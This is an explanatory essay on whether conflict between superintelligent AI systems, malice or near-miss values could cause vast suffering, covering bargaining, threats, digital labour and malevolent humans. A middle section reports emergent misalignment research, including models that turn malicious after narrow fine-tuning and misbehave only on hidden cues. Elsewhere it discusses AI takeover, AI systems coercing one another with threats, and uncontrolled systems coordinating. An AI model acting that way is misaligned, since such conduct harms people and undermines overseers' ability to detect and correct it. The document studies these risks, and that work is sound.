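The history of human wars gives some reason to take unusually large wars seriously. *How bad could a war get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a review of six papers and a book that fitted a power law to the number of battle deaths per war. The average exponent was 1.60. Under a power law with that exponent, wars that kill at least ten million people would be about a quarter as common as wars that kill at least one million, so most expected deaths come from the few largest wars. The size of the human population limits how many people a war can kill. Wars between AI systems might have a much higher limit, but nobody knows whether they would follow the same pattern. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. Existential catastrophes include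 human extinction, which need not involve suffering on a cosmic scale.

The more worrying possibility may be a ruthless victor. A system that won by working its digital labourers as hard as it could might keep doing so, with no rival left to stop it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Tomasik doubts that slavery would have lasted forever even if the South had won the American Civil War. However, an AI system that had locked in its goals might never stop exploiting its labourers. The victor could also be human. Martin considers a future in which an ideology uses AI to gain permanent control of humanity, but has the initial intuition that this is less plausible than AI-driven war because totalitarian states are rare.

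Wars between humans could affect which AI systems get built. Tomasik observes that countries have built nuclear weapons in response to international conflict, and that war makes governments hurry and take risks. He guesses that a future shaped by a race to build general AI could be anywhere from 10% to 1,000% worse than one shaped by slow, careful development, so he is very unsure how large the effect is. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he adds that a country in a cold war would be unlikely to build an AI that gives weight to its enemy's values. If those values included concern for digital minds, leaving them out could matter long after the conflict ended.

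A peace settlement could also leave a great deal of suffering in place. Two systems might agree to divide the galaxies between them and not interfere in each other's territory. Baumann thinks the distances could make attacks very hard, which would protect both sides from invasion. It would also mean that neither could stop or deter the other from running suffering minds at home. For this reason he suspects strong defences may be even more dangerous than strong offensive weapons when it comes to s-risks. He believes enforcing a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberate harm and threats of it, would plausibly prevent the worst outcomes. But such a ban would not cover workers whose suffering is a by-product of their owner's projects.

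## The case that conflict between superintelligent systems would rarely cause vast suffering

People who doubt that AI conflict would cause vast suffering make two separate claims. One is that conflict would be rare, because a powerful system would have no rivals or would come to terms with them. The other is that conflict would seldom involve much suffering even if it happened, for example because the machines fighting felt nothing. Someone can believe either claim without the other, just as a diplomat may think nuclear war very unlikely but still expect it to be horrible. Expected suffering depends on both the chance of conflict and the suffering it would cause, so a sceptic can argue for a low total by establishing one claim firmly or both moderately well.

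### One winner and no rivals

If a single power controlled the world, it would have no rival to coerce. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) describes how this could happen. A developer races to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as humans at any task) that can improve itself. If the AGI improves fast enough, it outpaces rivals that were only slightly behind, then cripples or destroys them. It then controls the future unless an expansionist alien civilisation arrives. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-maker at the top a singleton. A coalition that took over and never split would also have no rivals left to fight.

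The argument depends heavily on the speed of improvement. Suppose the leading project is three months ahead. If every project's capability doubles once a week, the leader is always about 8,000 times as capable as the runner-up. If it doubles once a year, the leader is only 19% more capable.

Millidge thinks several competing powers are the more likely outcome. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading projects are closely matched.

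The race could also cause a war before anyone wins it, since a state that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to "trample" its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. Such a commitment looks hard to make if the adversaries are already sure that the United States would gain this advantage and abuse it. If they are unsure, which is the more realistic case according to the paper, measures of restraint might reassure them enough to prevent a war. A war between states on Earth would probably be too small to count as an s-risk, so this possibility only slightly weakens the single-winner argument.

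A more serious limitation is that a single winner would end conflict but not necessarily suffering. Millidge expects a misaligned winner to turn everything into paperclips at best and to cause s-risks at worst. The argument therefore gives good reason to worry less about threats and wars, but very little reason to worry less about s-risks in general.

### Settlements and mergers

If several powers do survive, they still have a reason not to fight. War uses up resources they could have divided, so there should be some agreement that both sides prefer to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates this with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature's diversity. If each side has an even chance of complete victory, which it values at 100, then fighting is worth 50 to each. The welfarists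 could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and to keep some copies of everything. If each side values this deal at 60, both get more than they would expect from fighting, and they get it for certain, without using up resources in a war.

Humans often miss such bargains because they misjudge each other or cannot trust each other's promises. AGI might reduce both problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AGI could help countries monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the errors and emotions that lead humans into war. It might also largely remove scarcity as a reason to fight.

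In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) proposed that AI systems could cooperate by merging into one. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees don't always act in the owners' interests. Dai argued that AI systems could avoid this second set of problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check the new system only once, during construction, which seems easier than proving what code an existing system is running. Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

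In symbols, the new system would maximise wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each of the original systems, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. But suppose that w is 0.6 and that one unit of resources yields one unit of either goal, however much of that goal already exists. Each unit spent on the first system's goal then adds 0.6 to the total, compared with 0.4 for the second's, so the new system spends everything on the first. The second system would have no reason to agree to that. The two could draw lots to decide which goal the new system pursues, or write a fixed division of resources into its goal, but they would still have to agree on the odds or the shares.

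Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect superintelligent systems to find ways to cooperate. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that two such systems could supervise the building of a third that both trust, and hand it power in small steps.

They also describe work by their institute, MIRI, on the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, two prisoners who both stay silent serve two years each, and two who inform on each other serve three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Each does better by informing whatever the other does, so by the standard analysis both inform and serve three years. MIRI's researchers studied programs that could read each other's code before choosing. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Despite the apparent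 circularity, the researchers proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if written in different programming languages.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect humans to benefit from such methods, because people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to know whether it will keep its word once it is superintelligent. Dai raised a related problem in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. An AI system that lets humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that does not. The systems that humans no longer control might therefore make peace most easily.

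One objection is that real AI systems may not be built in a way that makes merging possible. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that they may have no explicit utility functions to average, and compares AI systems reading each other's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Dai's proposal doesn't strictly require explicit utility functions or the ability to read each other's code, because two systems could negotiate the design of a successor whose workings were simpler than their own, though they would still need to be able to build it.

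*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written by Clifton for CLR, is probably the best reply to the settlement argument. AI systems might be able to start destructive wars well before they can inspect an opponent or design a trustworthy successor. Building more transparent successors could also take so long that a system falls dangerously behind. Even mature systems might make incompatible commitments before either learns what the other has done. The settlement argument is therefore strongest for long-established superintelligences and weakest for the first powerful systems, whose early mistakes might be hard to undo.

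### Disabling an opponent without tormenting it

The next argument is that although some systems will fight, their fighting would not involve much suffering. A system that wants its rival's computers and power plants has a reason to win quickly and keep them in working order. Switching the rival off would be enough, and the winner would gain nothing by making it suffer, if it can suffer at all.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* gives some support to this view. An AGI could choose precisely which systems to attack, whereas a nuclear weapon destroys everything around its target. It could also enter an enemy's radar or communications long before doing any damage, and most people might not learn of such a war until it was over.

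Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to captives. He considers a superintelligent AI that has enslaved humanity and cares only about how much humans produce. If it plans far ahead, it gives them food, healthcare and education whenever these raise long-run output. He argues that its self-interest is "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", because it has no reason to torture people if torture lowers output.

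The disabling argument works well for wars over resources, but it does not cover cruelty that has a purpose. It barely applies to threats that are carried out, because minds created as hostages don't need to do any work, and if the coercer has bound itself to punish a refusal, switching the target off would not honour that commitment. It also doesn't apply to digital workers whose suffering makes them more productive.

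Precise weapons could also make war more common. Leaders may hesitate to use nuclear weapons because they are so destructive, but *AI and the Probability of Conflict* warns that leaders may not hesitate to use an AGI. If wars became ten times as common and each caused a tenth of the suffering, the expected total suffering would stay the same.

Some systems might also want to hurt their opponents. Clifton considers pure spite, in which an agent acts as though its goal were to minimise another's utility, and unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement other than the one it wants. He thinks the extreme versions quite unlikely, but milder versions also make fighting more attractive, and training could produce them by accident. Suppose developers keep whichever of two agents scores higher. An agent with 10 points faces a rival with 12,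 and can give up 1 point to take away 4 of the rival's. If it does, it wins by 9 to 8. Training that rewards such choices could teach a system to value its rival's losses.

### Peaceful coexistence

Powerful parties with different aims often live side by side without merging or formally dividing everything between them. They may trade, avoid each other or take no interest in each other. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of humans and institutions, and that it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. It proposes expanding this arrangement to include AI systems instead of building one system to rule everyone.

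Much of this literature is about whether humans could live alongside AI. Dai's 2019 post quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the locals to respect their property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned. Dai replies that systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protected humans.

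Thompson's model, which does not rely on the law, has several superintelligent systems, each able to rob the humans in its own area but not its rivals. If one steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's area. Suppose stealing everything brings a system 10 units now and 2 in every later period, while taking a moderate share brings 5 in every period. The moderate share is worth more if the system values income at more than 62.5% of what it would value the same income one period earlier. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. Even with nowhere to flee, humans would fare better under a patient ruler than an impatient one, since a ruler that takes everything leaves them little reason to produce more.

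Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that mutualism between humans and AI lasts only while the weaker side has leverage. His model compares the bargain that humans would reach with AI to their situation before AI existed. If AI made resources four times as productive in human hands, humans would need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that did not care about humans would leave them more than a quarter only if it needed them enough. If it could produce at least 75% as much with all the resources and no human contribution, no trade would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. Once it needed nothing from humans, they could get more than a quarter only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. Mohseni assumes that this becomes harder as AI grows more capable.

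The result matters less for AI systems of similar strength, because each could do serious damage to the other. But their peace might last only while they remained roughly equal. They would also have a reason to threaten each other. In bargaining theory, the terms of an agreement depend partly on what each side could do to the other if talks failed, so a party can improve its terms by making failure worse for its opponent. Two systems could coexist for a very long time on terms one had extorted from the other.

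Compatible goals would not guarantee peace either. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but they would have a reason to fight over energy if each project might fail without enough of it. *The polarity problem* describes advantages of a world with many superintelligent systems, including that humans could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do today. It also warns of long, indecisive wars in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty".

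These objections don't show that coexistence would end in vast suffering. The losers in Mohseni's model might be poor or extinct without anyone tormenting them. But we can't infer from many examples of peaceful coexistence how bad the exceptions would be, and a few exceptions could account for most of the expected suffering.

### Too many guesses

A sceptic can combine several of these arguments without being certain of any. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance of a single winner, that rivals, if they exist, would settle their differences 95% of the time, and that 90% of the remaining conflicts would end with one side quickly disabling the other. The chance of a conflict that causes vast suffering is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.15%. That estimate may be too low, because settlement and quick disabling could fail for the same reason. A system that had bound itself to punish refusal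 would neither settle nor stop at disabling its opponent. If such commitments caused half of all failed settlements, and all of those conflicts caused vast suffering, the chance would be at least 0.75%.

DiGiovanni acknowledges the objection that numbers like these are speculative, since nobody has direct evidence for them. No AI system has ever controlled a galaxy or tortured digital hostages, and the case for worrying about it depends on a combination of assumptions about technology, consciousness and bargaining. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of victims can also make almost any scenario look important, because assuming more victims can offset even a very low probability. A critic can reasonably refuse to let such calculations decide what people should do.

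The best reply is that an unknown probability isn't necessarily tiny. Giving each of the five links in the argument about threats a 5% chance instead of 50% would cut the probability of the whole chain from about 3% to one in three million, but little evidence supports the lower figure. The reassuring arguments are also speculative. AI systems have not yet merged in the way Dai describes, and FairBot succeeded in a simple game where each program could read the other's code. The lack of evidence should make people less confident in either direction, though it doesn't make every guess equally plausible.

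Critics can also object that even if the danger is real, nobody knows which actions would help. Clifton partly agrees, warning that even if perfect commitment and openness would prevent some kinds of conflict, a small improvement in either could make them worse, for instance by encouraging more threats. Helping one project gain a decisive lead might prevent a war between AI systems but leave a cruel or careless winner in control of the future.

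Some precautions look more clearly useful. Clifton suggests removing training environments that reward spite, provided this does not make a system less competitive, and telling human overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an AI. Less spiteful and more cautious systems would be useful even if no conflict reached an astronomical scale, so the objection from speculation has little force against these precautions. It is a much stronger objection to CLR's claim that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, because ranking threats that highly requires at least a rough idea of how probable they are.

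## The case that accidents, malevolence or near misses matter more

CLR's claim ranks threats above other causes of suffering, so it would also be wrong if another cause produced more. The main alternatives are that a powerful agent might cause suffering as a by-product of its work, out of malice, or because its designers tried to give it good values and got a detail wrong. None of these requires an opponent, so the reasons for expecting AI conflict to be rare don't apply to them.

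### Suffering as a by-product

Slavery and factory farming are the main precedents for incidental s-risks. Plantation owners wanted sugar and cotton, meat companies want cheap meat, and most people who buy chicken wish chickens no harm. Breeders gain nothing from lameness in chickens, but they select for fast growth because it is profitable even when it hurts the birds' legs. In 2020 people killed about nine land animals for meat for every human alive. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, DiGiovanni calls it plausible that the rise of factory farming caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. If so, the largest increase in suffering that humans have caused had little to do with hostility.

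Digital workers might find it even harder to get help than slaves did. Slaves could speak, escape and revolt, and free people could see that they suffered as anyone else would. A digital worker might be able to talk, but its owner could train it never to complain, and if it did complain, nobody would know whether to believe it. One essay in the Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue concludes that programs trained by reward and penalty have some chance of being sentient on plausible theories of consciousness, which is a much weaker claim than that they suffer.

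One reason to rank the suffering of digital workers above conflict is that their owners profit from their work and so have a reason to create more of them, whereas carrying out a threat uses up a coercer's resources. Suppose a civilisation spends a millionth of its resources on carrying out threats and half on digital labour, and that every mind takes the same resources to run. If only one worker in a thousand suffers, there are still 500 times as many suffering workers as minds made to suffer by threats.

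But the victims of a threat might suffer much more intensely than workers, because a coercer wants their suffering to be severe and an employer does not. In this example, threats would cause more suffering overall if each victim suffered more than 500 times as much as a worker.

Research is another possible source of suffering. Scientists have experimented on animals, and sometimes on people without their consent, because the results were useful. A civilisation with far more computing power could experiment on digital minds for the same reason, or run the detailed simulations of evolving life that DiGiovanni describes. Peace might leave it with more resources for both.

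If future settlers spread wildlife to other planets, each planet might repeat something like the suffering of Earth's whole evolutionary history. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives for this are fairly weak, but notes that people who value untouched nature for its own sake would not accept digital minds as a substitute.

Keeping AI under human control would not necessarily prevent any of this, since humans themselves built factory farms. DiGiovanni doubts that people with ordinary values would reliably avoid causing great suffering to digital minds. An AI that shared those values might even be especially motivated to spread sentient life, without ensuring that the lives were good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering.

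Optimists reply that people tend to stop causing this kind of suffering once they can afford to. People have extended moral concern to more beings over time, and meat grown from cells might end the demand for farmed animals. Some researchers also expect that designers could make digital minds both happier and more productive than biological ones. If contented workers cost no more than miserable ones, even slight concern for their welfare would protect them, though an owner with no concern would keep the miserable design if it were even slightly cheaper.

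### Sadistic and vengeful people

Some people do want others to suffer. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider what might happen if such a person controlled advanced AI. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). People who have one of these traits tend to have the others and often want power.

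Hitler, Mao and Stalin are the main examples of malevolence. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, one of his ministers, recalled that Hitler had the film shown over and over.

All three dictators eventually died, and other people could resist them while they lived. Althaus and Baumann fear that technology could remove both limits. They imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AGI and the ability to live forever by uploading his mind. If he gained permanent control of the world, nobody would be left to restrain his cruelty. He would not need a target that cared about suffering or a refused demand to punish, and he would have no reason to stop once he had won. In this case, success at making AI obedient could also make matters worse.

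Vengeance may be a more common motive than sadism. DiGiovanni points out that many people believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to reform them or deter others. Hostility towards outsiders can strengthen that belief. A ruler who thought traitors deserved endless punishment could therefore cause enormous suffering without enjoying it.

Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). The estimate was 1.2% when they used a checklist that heavily weights criminal behaviour, and 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, such as managers and executives.

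Moshagen and colleagues argue that all these traits share a common core called the Dark Factor. They have published questionnaire answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 17% agreed that they would like to make certain people suffer, even if it meant joining them in hell. About 21% said they would accept a punch if someone they disliked got two.

These numbers show that spite is not rare, but someone who daydreams about hurting an enemy might be horrified by the chance to torture millions. People can also easily lie on questionnaires. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to avoid diagnosis, because they have enough self-control to stay out of prison and enough charm to seem kind. Standard measures of psychopathy count impulsiveness along with cruelty, although a cruel person who can plan patiently is probably more dangerous than one who can't. They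 therefore recommend developing tests that nobody can cheat, which might involve interviewing a person's former colleagues.

Althaus and Baumann question their own historical argument, since political instability and extreme ideologies might explain the great atrocities better than any leader's personality does, and historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war and totalitarianism, and they call the evidence for this fairly weak.

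Malevolence also partly overlaps with conflict. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders as in a comparison group. Of the offenders, 45% had convictions for robbery or extortion. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are probably more willing than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. An AI system might pick up the same tendencies from malevolent people.

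### How training can make an AI system malicious

The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier experiments dealt mainly with traits that might lead AI systems to cause suffering through conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* now also covers motives for creating suffering outside conflict, such as sadism, spite and a desire to punish. The agenda explains that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. It defines a persona as a set of traits that tend to occur together in a language model's training text. A model trained to show one of these traits may start to show the others.

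Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the author's apparent intentions seemed to matter more than the code itself.

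*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice made models slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice did. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

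This persona seems to exist before anyone fine-tunes the model. Nadaf identified a similar pattern in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-14B, and blocked it while fine-tuning the model on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But Nadaf tested only one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method is not yet a practical remedy.

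Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such personas by searching a million web documents for text that activated the relevant patterns in four models. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did, so sinister subject matter alone is not enough to produce the effect.

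The misaligned chatbots behaved more like human villains, whereas people often assume that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to humans, like a system built only to make paperclips. This matters for s-risks because, if more powerful systems went wrong in the same way, malice would be more likely than the paperclip example suggests.

The effect may be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training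 examples contained insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned under normal conditions, but 25% were misaligned when it was instructed to format them as code. Some models still misbehaved in response to such cues after training on 10,000 harmless examples.

Reported misalignment rates depend heavily on who measures them and how. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers in different ways and got rates between 3.7% and 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd material, and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Some of what looks like malice may therefore be a general effect of unusual training. That can't easily explain the largest effects. In *Activation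 Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

Models also differ greatly in how much fine-tuning worsens their behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, abuse and hostility to humans. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst behaviour the test could register. Models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size.

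The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this is not clearly encouraging. The training method left part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design untouched, so it may have had little effect on that model. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. Ministral-3-14B, at the high end, also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes.

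These experiments show that some current models can take on malicious characters, and that training can bring those characters out by accident. They don't show that an AI system would make suffering its goal. The researchers mostly scored short answers to questions, and recommending bank robbery is a long way from planning to torture anyone. It is much less clear whether a powerful system would keep such a character while pursuing plans that lasted for years.

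### Almost the right values

Most possible goals, such as making paperclips, have nothing to do with suffering. In a near miss, by contrast, an AI's goals come close to human values but contain an error that makes it produce what those values condemn. As DiGiovanni explains, designers who want an AI to prevent suffering have to make suffering highly relevant to its decisions. If they succeed but make a mistake elsewhere, the AI could try to increase suffering instead.

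Suppose the designers want an AI to maximise H − S, where H is the amount of happiness in the world and S the amount of suffering. If an error reverses the sign, the AI maximises S − H, so it tries to create as much suffering and as little happiness as it can. An AI with the right formula might also measure happiness wrongly. If it relied on what minds report, it could fill its computers with minds that say they are blissful while they are in agony.

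An AI that maximised suffering could do more damage than a coercer with the same resources, because it would use everything it controlled to cause suffering for as long as it could, whereas a coercer would prefer to use none of its resources that way.

OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a bug reversed the goal, and the model learned to write what they rated lowest. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. DiGiovanni presents this as a low-stakes example of a near miss.

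This case is easy to overinterpret. Reversing the ratings alone would usually have produced gibberish. The text stayed fluent only because the same bug also reversed a second part of the training, which was meant to keep the writing natural. Anyone who read the output would have noticed the problem, and a company that tested a powerful system before releasing it would probably catch a complete reversal. The model also learned to produce text that raters had marked down, which is very different from understanding what people value and working against it.

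A partial error might be harder to catch. Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance, and some of them became malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that passed ordinary tests and misbehaved only when a question resembled the bad part of their training. So a reversed reward in one part of a long training process could have wide effects that ordinary tests miss. But these models did not try to maximise suffering either.

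Most errors in an AI's values would probably not lead to suffering. An AI that cared slightly too much about music, or slightly too little about privacy, might still create a pleasant world. For near misses to matter more than conflict, designers would have to almost succeed in giving an AI good values, but make one of the few errors that would lead an AI concerned with suffering to cause more of it.

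This possibility complicates the case for work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems share or follow human values. Suppose that without more of this work, a powerful AI has a 90% chance of being indifferent to suffering, a 9.9% chance of having good values and a 0.1% chance of being a near miss. More work changes these chances to 49%, 50% and 1%. If an AI with good values causes no suffering, an indifferent one causes one unit and a near miss causes 1,000, the work raises expected suffering from 1.9 units to about 10.5. If a near miss causes only 10 units, the work lowers expected suffering from 0.91 units to 0.59. At about 46 units per near miss, the work leaves expected suffering unchanged. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether more alignment work would actually raise or lower expected suffering.

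DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks, though it could prevent some of them by keeping power away from a system that was indifferent to suffering or quick to fight. Another essay in the Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue recommends "fail-safe" measures, which aim to avert the worst outcomes if alignment fails rather than secure the best one. To guard against near misses, designers could look for ways to build an AI whose most likely errors would leave it indifferent to suffering.

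## Must someone care about suffering for conflict to produce it?

An AI system that is indifferent to suffering has an advantage in a dispute because nobody can coerce it by threatening to make anyone suffer. As the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a coercer needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". If a system wants only steel, a threat has to put its steel at risk. CLR's argument about threats therefore seems to require at least one powerful agent that dislikes suffering, whereas a war can cause suffering as a by-product even if nobody minds it.

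### Four pairings of coercer and target

The most efficient threat is the one that influences the target most relative to what the coercer would lose by carrying it out. Which threat that is depends on the values of both sides.

| Coercer | Target | Cheapest effective threat | Suffering if the coercer carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to welfare | Indifferent to welfare | Destroying the target's materials | Little, and only by accident |
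| Indifferent to welfare | Aligned with humans | Creating minds that suffer | Potentially vast |
| Aligned with one human group | Aligned with another | Harming something only the target's group values | Small, unless that something is its people |
| Wants others to suffer | Aligned with humans | Creating minds that suffer, at little or no net cost | Potentially vast |

Suppose two systems that are indifferent to suffering share a planet, one making paperclips and the other making staples. Each could threaten the other's mines and furnaces. If a system only wants more paperclips, the worst possible outcome is having none, so the most a threat can do is take away everything it has and hopes to get. A system that wanted a world without staples would be easier to threaten. Its rival could keep making staples on its own territory, just as a coercer could keep creating suffering minds if its target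 cared about them. An agent is exposed to this kind of threat when it strongly dislikes something that a rival can produce with few resources, and suffering is only one example. The paperclip maker's workers might be sentient, but its rival would gain nothing by hurting them if killing them stopped production just as well.

The staple maker has far more leverage over a system that wants people to live well than over the paperclip maker. In the earlier example with invented figures, one unit of resources could destroy property that the target values at 3, or create suffering that the target values at minus 50.

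Even a little concern for people would remove most of a coercer's leverage, because the coercer would share some of the target's loss. Suppose that carrying out a threat harms the target by 50 units and an indifferent coercer by 1. A coercer that minds the target's suffering a fraction c as much as the target does would lose 1 + 50c units, so Baumann's threat ratio (harm to the target divided by cost to the coercer) would be 50 / (1 + 50c). The ratio falls from 50 to 8.3 when c is 0.1, and to 1.9 when c is 0.5. When c is 1, the coercer would hurt itself slightly more than its target.

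If two AI systems serve different human groups, each would do better to threaten things that only the other's group values. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both value worship but have different deities. Either could threaten to wreck the other's temples without losing anything they hold sacred themselves. In one of Clifton's examples, by contrast, two countries claim the same holy site and cannot divide it. Neither could threaten to demolish the site without giving up what it wants. They might still go to war over it, because even if they held a lottery for the site, the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so.

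This protection depends on how far each group's concern for others extends. A system whose owners care only about their own people can treat the other group's people much as an indifferent system would. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that hostility to outsiders seems to have played a large role in historical genocides. Human mediators might also be too slow to help. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems would inherit their owners' conflicting intentions and act on them faster than any human process could resolve the conflicts.

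Even a coercer that wants to hurt its target would not always cause suffering. A spiteful agent wants to frustrate its opponent's preferences, so against a paperclip maker it would destroy paperclips. It would have a reason to create suffering only if its opponent cared about suffering or disliked its own. A sadist values suffering directly, so it would have a reason to create suffering even if no one else cared about it.

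Sadism also makes threats more believable. If a coercer gets satisfaction worth 0.6 units from suffering that takes 1 unit to create, it loses only 0.4 units by carrying out the threat, and the threat ratio rises from 50 to 125. If the satisfaction is worth more than 1 unit, the coercer would create the suffering anyway, so it is not making a threat. It could still agree to hold back in exchange for something, but the target would have to offer more than the coercer would gain from creating the suffering.

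AI systems could also be vengeful, and Macé and colleagues describe how training could make them so. Agents in training might cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If none of them ever betrays another, the punishment never happens, so training does nothing to correct its severity.

### Targets that fear something else

A human-aligned target might fear destruction more than suffering. Schelling remarks that poisoning dogs is cheaper than raising them, in the preface to *Arms and Influence* (reproduced in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power*). Suppose creating suffering would do 50 units of harm by the target's values, while one unit of weapons could destroy part of a settlement that the target values at 500. If the attack has a 20% chance of getting past the defences, the expected harm is 100, and destruction is the better threat. If the chance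 is only 5%, the expected harm is 25, and suffering is the better threat. A coercer would therefore prefer destruction when something the target values highly is poorly defended. Killing billions of happy people would be a catastrophe, but it would add little suffering if they died quickly.

The target of a threat may be unsure how much weight to give suffering. Suppose it is 90% confident that suffering and happiness count equally, and gives a 10% chance to the view that suffering counts a hundred times as heavily. If the threatened suffering has a value of −50 on the first view, it has a value of −5,000 on the second, and the average weighted by the target's confidence is −545. If the target could also turn each unit of resources into happiness that it values at 50, it would give up almost 11 units to prevent the suffering, instead of the 1 unit it would give up if it were certain of the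 first view. A coercer could therefore exploit a moral view that its target thinks is probably wrong.

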